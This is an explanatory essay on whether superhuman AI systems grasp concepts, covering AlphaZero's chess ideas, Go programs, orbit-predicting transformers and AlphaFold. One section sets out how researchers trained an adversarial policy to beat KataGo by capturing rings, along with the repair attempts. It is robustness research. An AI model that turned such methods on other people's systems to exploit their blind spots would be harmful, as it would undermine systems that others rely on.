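The players may also have learned AlphaZero's preferences between equally good moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which strong players today consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as much. Someone who learned from one of these networks would come to prefer the reply it favoured, and would agree with it more often without playing any better. The same problem could have affected the grandmasters' test,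 because the researchers didn't remove puzzles in which another move was nearly as good as AlphaZero's.

Taste can't explain everything, though, because if Qc1 really is the only way to keep the advantage, then preferring it is correct. A fairer test would score each answer by how much it reduces the player's winning chances, so that a grandmaster who chose an equally good alternative would lose no points.

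A chess blogger raises a different doubt in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Players often know an idea and even notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a strong move somewhere in the variations. For example, every grandmaster knows about provoking a pawn to advance, but they may not see on move 9 that a queen sacrifice four moves later depends on it. In that case AlphaZero is better at calculation, and M−H contains fewer new concepts than it appears to.

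This could well explain why the players started at 25%. It explains their rise to 47% less well, since nobody's ability to calculate improves that much from studying a dozen puzzles. Perhaps they learned which moves were worth calculating, which would be something like a concept. Schut and colleagues say that the ingredients are often familiar and that the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the bishop puzzle shares with another puzzle for the same concept, in which White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. When they calculated how that concept's vector relates to concepts with human names, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which are common to a great many chess plans.

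The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero's solutions, but the evidence that they learned the particular concepts the method had found is considerably weaker. The cleanest way to tell would be to teach each player some concepts and then test them on both those and others they hadn't studied. If scores rose equally on both, the players had learned something general rather than the specific concepts they were taught.

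Nobody seems to have published a replication or a larger version of the human study. DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games, and the players' individual answers are private. But the puzzles from the experiment are public, and Leela is an open-source program of the same type, so another group could run a controlled version if it could recruit enough strong players.

### What success and failure can show

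A successful lesson shows that an idea was new to humans rather than beyond their understanding, even if it looked strange at first. On the concept that includes the bishop manoeuvre, one player scored 0 of 4 before the lesson and 2 of 4 after it. If that gain is real, the player learned at least part of the concept in the limited time available.

We learn less about AlphaZero from the grandmasters' success. Unlike the endgame table that John Roycroft studied, AlphaZero may have contained ideas that could be taught, since the puzzles shared a pattern in its activations and a second network learned from them. But AlphaZero explained nothing. The researchers' method selected and grouped the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out what the moves were for. This falls well short of Krenn and colleagues' test with the referee, which requires an explanation.

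On five of the thirteen concepts, the players did no better after the lesson than before it. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The teaching was bad. Four solved examples without a word of explanation may be too few, or the new puzzles may have been harder than the old ones.
- There was no concept. The vector may have tied together positions that have nothing important in common.
- The concept is closed to humans, and no teaching would have helped.

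The AI pupil helps with the second of these. If another network learns from the puzzles and improves on unseen ones, the puzzles probably do have something in common. But the pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same kind of network, so its success is only weak evidence that a person could learn the same thing. The filter may also have removed the most interesting ideas. It rejected nearly all the candidates, and it would have rejected an idea that was too hard for the pupil along with the meaningless ones.

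The remaining explanations are bad teaching and a real human limit, and a failed lesson looks the same in both cases. In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues describe an example in which the learning failed, and consider that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people. In the journal version, they suggest improving the teaching by giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. Players could then find out why their own plans fail. If a player succeeded after that, the original lesson was at fault, while another failure would make a human limit somewhat more likely.

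## Go programs: superhuman play with mistakes a beginner would avoid

The four grandmasters had a handful of puzzles to learn AlphaZero's ideas from. Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years, and their play has changed in that time. But programs of the same kind also lose to a plan a beginner could stop.

### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to it along the lines are its *liberties*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones there have six. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty, then takes its stones off the board.

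A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it against good defence. It can become permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty points, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Strong players can often tell many moves ahead which groups will live. A group of any shape, whether a line, a clump or a ring, is captured when it loses its last liberty.

### Move 37 and the professionals who came after

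In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move conventionally thought to give away too much territory. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. An AlphaGo network trained to predict human moves estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

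Move 37 was clearly new to humans, and people could appreciate it afterwards. But it is weak evidence of understanding, because people picked it out in hindsight and AlphaGo gave no reason for it. Two games later, Lee played an equally surprising move, and AlphaGo replied so badly that it lost.

Larger records of play are more informative. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose after such programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier new moves. But as in the grandmasters' test, players could score better just by memorising a program's preferences.

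In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, which is harder to memorise. Tension is high when what happens to many groups and disputed areas depends on what happens to the others. They used KataGo, a free superhuman program, to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, then added a stone at random and recorded how the predictions shifted. If the predictions for two groups repeatedly shifted together, or in opposite directions, the groups were strongly linked. The links form a matrix, and the tension is its largest eigenvalue, which grows when many strong links connect the same parts of the board.

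Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. AlphaGo can't be the only cause, since the rise began before it appeared, although Cerioli and colleagues point out that the earlier rise coincided with advances in weaker programs. There was no control group of professionals without computers, but better moves and more complicated positions together suggest that the players learned more than a list of openings. The players also struggled with the new positions, making errors more often as unresolved fights accumulated.

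### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo is built and trained much like AlphaZero. The researchers trained an attacker program differently, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's next move. This training rewarded the attacker for finding KataGo's mistakes, whether or not its moves would work against other opponents.

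The first attacker found a cheap trick. It got KataGo to pass when passing ended the game in a loss, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained another attacker, which found something more interesting:

1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up into a ring.
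3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Until move 189 of one game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

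KataGo's strength depends partly on how many positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 positions, it is already much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays badly enough that amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached roughly the rank of a novice.

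Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and tried the ring plan without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the plan against several other top programs. This is a successful teaching test, because a person learned a new idea that a machine had discovered. It is unusual because the idea was about another machine's blind spot.

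### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). First, they attacked newer KataGo networks that had practised much more with rings. Second, they ran their own nine rounds of training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. Third, they built a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network passes information mainly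 between neighbouring points, and the researchers wanted to know whether this caused the weakness.

The table shows how often an attacker that captured rings beat each program.

| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
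| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't rank the programs. Every program remained vulnerable even with enough search to make KataGo far stronger than any human, or the transformer program about as strong as the best humans. The repairs made attacks require more computation, and each repaired KataGo usually beat the attackers it had practised against. But it lost to new attackers that made rings of a different size or put a different shape inside them. To human players, these differences are minor and hardly affect how to defend.

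One new attack, which did not involve a ring, led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit. The rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped the network from capturing back. The attacker won 91% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when it searched more deeply.

### No concept, or a concept with a gap?

Wu suspects that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again, so a ring with two liberties might look as if it had four or six. This is only a hypothesis, and it may be incomplete, because KataGo also receives liberty counts from ordinary code as part of its input.

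Whatever the mechanism, the ring itself seems to matter. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed in the colour of a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. The change didn't affect any group's liberties, which groups would live or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point. A person who understood why groups live would ignore it, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

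The case that KataGo has a concept with a gap starts from what it gets right, since no player could beat professionals while misjudging ordinary groups. Its errors with rings also form a pattern, as Queloz and Beckmann expect from an agent whose picture of a subject is sound but too simple. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would have done little to refine that picture.

The failed repairs suggest that the network learned something less general than the concept of a living group. If it had the concept and was missing only one exception, a moderate number of examples should have taught it the exception. But practice with one sort of ring gave poor protection against another. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this, because 18% of the games used to train KataGo in the nine-round contest were against the latest attacker. The network may have learned many local patterns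 that together imitate the concept on nearly every shape that occurs in practice.

KataGo probably has part of what humans mean by a living group, but not the part that applies to every shape. A beginner learns the general part from one sentence of the rules, but is very bad at judging which of two complicated groups will survive. Whether the part KataGo has counts as a "concept" depends on how general a concept has to be.

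### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has warned against reading too much into failures like these. In 2020 he applied to machines a distinction that linguists and psychologists draw between people's *competence*, which is what they know, and their *performance*, which is what they do. Performance can fall short of competence for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, a tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. Firestone argued that a fair comparison between humans and machines must allow for the different limits each works under.

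We can test some of these excuses for KataGo. The slow movement of information across its network does not seem to be the only cause, because a vision transformer should have avoided that problem but made the same kind of mistake. More search time evidently makes up for some of the network's misjudgements without removing them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move after examining 1,600 continuations. When it examined 500,000, it put a winning move first in eight of them. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

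Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, compare such blind spots to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards, even after you measure them. A creature immune to the illusion might find this mistake as absurd as we find KataGo's, but we don't conclude from it that humans have no concept of length.

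The comparison is fair in that the weakness with rings also persists after a good deal of correction. But someone who knows about the illusion stops trusting their eyes and uses a ruler, whereas KataGo has no separate method to fall back on when a ring appears. Humans have had an easier test, though. Nobody can make a fixed copy of a professional player and let a machine practise against the copy until it finds a flaw, so people may have similar undiscovered gaps.

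### When a test made for humans misleads

A human who played as well as KataGo would see that a ring was about to die. We rely on the same kind of expectation when we use exams such as the bar exam to judge understanding. In a 2025 study of large language models, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued that this expectation is valid for machines only if they misunderstand things in the ways people do. Otherwise a machine can pass an exam with only "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

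"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model had to define a concept, then recognise examples of it, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The definitions were right about 94% of the time, but models that had defined a concept correctly often failed to apply it. One model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. People also fail to apply definitions they have memorised, but few would fail in this way. Newer models may well do better, but the argument about exams would still apply to them, because a higher score on questions written for people doesn't show that the remaining errors are ones people would make.

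Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, found a similar split in a language model trained to recommend and explain Go moves. *Atari* is the Go term for a move that leaves an enemy group with exactly one liberty. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the placement of one stone, which determined whether a given move was atari. After further training on Go terms, the model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, while random guessing would get 25%. In 58.1% of pairs it answered "atari" both times, so it was probably responding to the look of a group in danger instead of counting liberties. The model had learned to use the word without reliably applying the definition, though they tested only this one model, which is weaker at Go than KataGo.

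Chess960 changes the conditions of ordinary chess by shuffling the starting order of the pieces on each player's back row. Memorised openings become useless, but the pieces move as before and the same strategic ideas apply. One transformer that chooses moves without searching ahead is rated about 2750 in ordinary chess, a level only the very best humans reach. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that its rating falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. Human grandmasters still play at grandmaster level in Chess960, even though they also lose their prepared openings.

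They also used probes to look for six human concepts in the network's activations. A probe trained on ordinary positions recognised "knight outposts", knights on well-protected advanced squares, with 83.6% accuracy, which fell to 72.4% on shuffled positions. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract ideas. The fall in playing strength is better evidence for this than the probe results, because a probe can fail on unfamiliar positions even if the network still represents the concept in another form. Researchers have also tested models of orbits and proteins under changed conditions.

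### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect such combinations of skill and error. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against one another, so they deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale from stupid to brilliant. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we know which abilities usually go together. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, even within one subject.

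This rules out two common inferences: that a system lacks general intelligence because it made a bizarre mistake, and that it has broader ability because it earned an excellent test score, as GPT-4 did on the bar exam. KataGo's blunders with rings don't make its other moves any worse, and its victories over professionals didn't guarantee that it could recognize a ring in danger.

The idea is less helpful for deciding whether a system understands a particular subject. If we can dismiss every failure as strange, no failure will count against understanding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw partly on research into image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that humans can't see, so a wrong label may reflect a nonhuman way of sorting pictures rather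 than confusion. KataGo's mistake can't be defended this way, because the rules of Go settle whether a group has been captured, and under those rules the ring was not safe.

These errors are also hard to find because they are so strange. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practiced against it and used it to evaluate their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring weakness until their attacking program did. Strong players had little reason to try a plan that would have failed against any strong human.

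## Models of orbits and proteins: right predictions tested for the law behind them

Physics makes gaps like KataGo's easier to look for, because researchers often know the law behind the data. They can work out what the law predicts in an unfamiliar case and compare that with the AI system's answer. Researchers have run this kind of test on networks that predict the paths of planets and on programs that predict the shapes of proteins, such as AlphaFold.

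### Two rules for one orbit

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. That was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained it with a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. So does a great deal that Kepler's ellipses can't predict, such as the tides.

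We can predict where the Earth will be tomorrow by following Kepler and continuing the curve of its orbit. We treat the orbit as a circle, with the Sun at (0, 0) and the Earth at (1, 0), measured in astronomical units (AU, the average distance between the two). The Earth moves 360°/365 around the circle in a day, which takes it to (0.99985, 0.01721).

A follower of Newton computes the Sun's pull. At its present speed of 6.283 AU a year, the Earth would travel 0.01721 AU straight ahead in a day, while the Sun pulls it inwards by ½ × 39.48 × (1/365)² = 0.00015 AU, where 39.48 is G times the Sun's mass in these units. The result is again (0.99985, 0.01721). Before rounding, the two answers differ by about 130 kilometres.

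If the Sun's mass doubled overnight, continuing the curve would give the same answer as before. But the pull would be twice as strong and would take the Earth to (0.99970, 0.01721), about 22,000 kilometres nearer the Sun than that answer. Someone using Newton's law would predict this correctly. This case separates the two rules more clearly than any number of ordinary orbits could.

### A planet predictor without Newton's law

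Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know which kind of rule a network learns from orbits alone. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded every body's position, once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the rest. The records contained no masses, speeds or forces. They then trained a *transformer*, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. For each coordinate, it chose among 7,000 possible values, much as a chatbot chooses the next word.

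The model's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming that each planet doesn't move.

A network could reach this accuracy with or without Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues gave it the new task of predicting the force on a planet. They *fine-tuned* the network, or trained it a little further on a small set of new examples, and looked at its predictions for cases the examples did not cover. Almost any network could learn this task from enough examples. But one that already worked with masses, distances and speeds should need only a few, just as a physicist who knows the force at a few points on an orbit can work out the rest.

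The researchers gave the network 1% of the forces for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the others poorly. They next fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran its predictions through *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of the predictions.

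| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance r. The search itself worked, because it found Newton's law all five times when the researchers ran it on the answers of a control program. That program received the true masses, positions and speeds and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases.

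Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows, because all five samples came from one network and one set of test systems. More likely, no short formula fits the network's answers, and the search for one returned a different poor fit for each sample.

The control program also had an advantage. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a star, so a planet's positions reveal very little about its mass, and the force depends on its mass. To make up for this, the researchers gave the network two force values from every test system and rescaled the forces in our own solar system so that mass no longer mattered. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses. The formula from that network was m₁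 / eʳ. This force does fall with distance, but between 1 and 10 AU it falls by a factor of about 8,000, while Newton's falls by a factor of 100.

A smaller experiment used three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. These models could surely recite Newton's law, so this looks like the potemkin understanding that other researchers found with rhyme schemes. But recognising an unlabelled quantity is harder than applying a law when asked, and newer models may do better.

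It isn't clear what the orbit network learned instead, but the same researchers found a clue in a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. To predict the next move, the network had only needed to keep track of which moves were legal.

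### Networks that do contain the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that networks like this can contain Newton's force. They attribute the original network's failure to how it received positions. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 values turns neighbouring positions into unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from the data which ones lie next to each other. They found that the original network had learned this only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network can't correctly compute a force that depends on 1/r².

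They trained new transformers on exact coordinates and added small random errors to the past positions, so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. When it had only the last two, a linear probe could recover the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.999). When it had the last 100, the probe recovered the force less accurately (R² about 0.9) but could recover the size and shape of the ellipse (R² about 0.998). Although both networks were trained to predict the same orbits, the first represented something like Newton's description of them, based on force, and the second something like Kepler's, based on ellipses.

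The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors than a force computed from two. Anyone who chose between the networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less well.

So an ordinary transformer can learn to compute a force that nobody gave it. But Liu and colleagues gave it a strong hint by limiting it to two positions, which they knew was all Newton's laws need. A network with only two positions to work from can hardly avoid computing something like the pull in the Earth example. Every planet in their simulations also orbited the same star, so the network never had to handle a star of a different mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newton-like network would predict better in conditions unlike its training. Doubling the star's mass would be one way to test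 this.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault, because fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network's weights unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe recovered a force that falls with the square of the distance, with a correlation above 0.90 on systems unlike those in training. With fine-tuning, the correlation could drop to about 0.05. The network's deeper layers had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

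Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In simulations of a supernova, a network that had failed to learn how the explosion develops still estimated the energy of the gas accurately after fine-tuning, evidently because it learned the answer during the fine-tuning itself.

Still, Vafa and colleagues had already raised the usual objection to probes, that the network may not use what the probe finds. Both findings may be correct, since the network may have computed something close to the force while predicting positions but not used it for a new task. Someone who equates understanding with having an internal model would give the network some credit for this, while someone who looks for abilities would give it very little.

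Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the original way of coding positions and changed the training. In one version, the network also had to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though the researchers didn't use the estimate when forecasting. In another version, the network learned to follow the same planet from one moment to the next. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 25 force values per orbit and tested them, without further training, on more elongated orbits and around stars of different mass. Following the same planet helped in some versions, and the gains in predicting the force's direction carried over to the changed orbits.

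That is progress on a test very like the one the original network failed, but direction is the easy part to get right, because gravity would point towards the star whether it weakened with the square of the distance, with the cube or not at all. Christou and colleagues also found that better estimates of physical quantities don't necessarily lead to better long-range forecasts.

Researchers can also test whether the predictions themselves obey a physical law. A planet or a frictionless pendulum keeps the same total energy as it moves, so the energy along a predicted path should stay constant. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that in paths from one kind of generative network, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the correct paths. This ratio may make the error sound larger than it is, because the energy in the correct paths hardly varies at all. But the check is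 simple and doesn't require examining the network's internal workings.

### AlphaFold and the energy of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines the shape into which the chain folds. Nobody can tell the shape just by looking at the sequence. In a contest called CASP, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet released. In 2020 a new version of DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperformed the other programs and the teams that combined programs with human judgement. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a paper on virus proteins, reports that AlphaFold's error was in some cases close to that of the measurements. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described the program in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

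AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution by comparing a protein with related proteins, many of them from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close together. In a cell, the protein chain folds without this information, settling into a low-energy arrangement roughly as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl.

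Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argued that AlphaFold had also learned something about this energy. An *energy function* gives every possible arrangement of the atoms a number, with lower numbers for more stable arrangements. There are so many arrangements that finding the one with the lowest energy is hard even with a perfect energy function. They suggested that AlphaFold uses the related proteins to find roughly the right region, then uses a learned approximation to the energy function to find the structure within it. If so, AlphaFold should be able to judge a proposed structure without any related proteins to compare, and they found that it could rank candidate structures by quality this way.

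*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* tested AlphaFold on LC8, a protein that binds to many others, and found that AlphaFold's scores correlated with measured binding strength. The study concludes that AlphaFold learned an energy function, but probably one that resembles nature's only near the minima, where the arrangement is stable. This is plausible, since AlphaFold learned from laboratory-measured structures, which are mostly stable.

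### Binding sites that no longer fit

AlphaFold 3 and other *co-folding* programs also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the molecules within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre, roughly the width of an atom) of their measured position, against 38% for the best earlier program. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such programs use the forces between atoms to make these predictions. They altered the binding site, the pocket where the molecule attaches, so that the molecule should no longer fit. A program that worked from physical forces would move the molecule elsewhere, while one that only recognised the protein would still put the molecule in its usual place.

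Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket help hold it. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP and gave the altered protein to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would remain bound.

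| All 11 amino acids replaced with | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four programs |
|---|---|---|
| (no change) | 61% | All place ATP in its pocket |
| Glycine, which is tiny | 42% | All keep it there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | Two keep it entirely in the pocket; two shift it but stay close |
| Amino acids with very different size and polarity | 0% | All keep it there, with little change in position |

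Atoms overlapped in several of the predictions, which is physically impossible. But the glycine result is weaker evidence than it seems. Changing the amino acids to glycine removes their hold on ATP but leaves plenty of room for it, and ATP still stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so a program that leaves ATP in the pocket may not be wrong. The other two changes are much fairer tests.

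CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the experiment with a drug-like molecule bound to MEK1, which wasn't. RoseTTAFold All-Atom never predicted the right position. The other three programs did, and they predicted almost the same position after every change. The researchers then made the changes in 285 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on all of them. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, the molecule stayed within 2 ångströms of its old position, whichever change they made. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was little help in detecting this. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% matched the original position before the changes, and 42 to 52% still did afterwards.

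The programs did better when the researchers altered the small molecule instead of the protein. When they replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two hardly moved it. They also added methyl groups one by one to a sugar, making it bulkier and less able to bind to its protein. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which was a response in the right direction but probably too early. Masters and colleagues count it as the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% of the time with two.

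Masters and colleagues offer a convincing explanation of why altered pockets had so little effect. Most of these programs first look up related proteins and known structures. Eleven changes in a long chain are unlikely to affect which relatives the search finds, so much of the input stays the same. The programs also can only output a structure, so they have to place the molecule somewhere even if it doesn't bind. They could have placed it loosely on the surface and reported low confidence, but they usually didn't. It would be informative to rerun the test without related proteins, which Roney and Ovchinnikov left out when they tested AlphaFold's energy function.

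Co-folding programs also rely on familiar cases when nobody has deliberately altered the test cases. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a 2026 benchmark, found that their accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data. Yet they are useful on new molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) tested them on 557 previously unreported molecules that bind to a coronavirus protein. The programs predicted the molecules' positions better than DOCK, a docking program that scores how well a molecule fits. But all 557 molecules do bind, and in the same pocket, so this success is compatible with the failures on altered pockets.

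### What failing a test rules out

If a system used Newton's law and the test gave it a fair chance to show this, it would have given Newton's force. A different answer therefore shows only that the system wasn't using the law on that task. Even that conclusion can fail if the change never reached the network, if fine-tuning damaged what was there, or if the examiner's expected answer was doubtful, as with glycine.

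Failing a valid test for the underlying law does not rule out understanding. Kepler would have failed the force test, since he didn't have Newton's law. Newton's law fails close to the Sun, where Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Both men still understood a great deal about orbits. Similarly, the co-folding programs' errors are strong evidence against a general grasp of the forces between atoms, but much weaker evidence against AlphaFold's knowledge of which folded shapes are stable.

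Passing is harder to interpret because it rules out only the shortcuts that would have given a different answer. Suppose you test a network on orbits like the Earth's, where the distance to the Sun stays between 0.983 and 1.017 AU. A force that falls as 1/r³ and equals Newton's at 1 AU differs from Newton's by less than 2% over that range, so a network with either rule could pass. At Jupiter's distance of 5.2 AU, the two forces differ by a factor of about five.

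How much a pass should raise our confidence depends on this ratio:

P(pass if it uses the law) / P(pass if it uses a shortcut)

Suppose you start out thinking the law and the shortcut equally likely, and a system with the law would pass the test 95% of the time. If a system with the shortcut would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises your confidence in the law from 50% to only 51%. If it would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises your confidence to 95%. But nobody can work out how often a shortcut would pass if they haven't thought of that shortcut, and strong Go players didn't think of KataGo's rings.

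Passing such a test also doesn't show where a program got the law. In the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill recommends building the laws of physics and chemistry into future programs. That may well make them more reliable, but a program that then passed would be using knowledge people already had.

### Who marks the answers

All of these tests needed an examiner who already knew the law, or at least trusted one. Vafa and colleagues computed the correct forces from Newton's formula, and they acknowledge that their method works only if someone specifies in advance what the network might have learned. Masters and colleagues relied on established chemistry and simulations based on it. Barman and colleagues' proposed benchmark has the same limit.

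Einstein's theory of gravity accounts for extra turning in Mercury's orbit that Newton's law does not explain. If astronomers in 1850 had had a network that had somehow learned Einstein's theory, they would have tested it against Newton's law and wrongly counted every disagreement as the network's mistake.

Barman and colleagues suggest marking an AI's answers once scientists have found the right ones, and that would have worked here too. The astronomers would have recorded the network's prediction for Mercury and later compared it with what the planet did. CASP does the same for proteins, and a laboratory could make the altered CDK2 and test whether ATP still binds. In each case the overseer needs a way to get the right answer but doesn't need to know it beforehand. For some questions, however, no experiment is possible.

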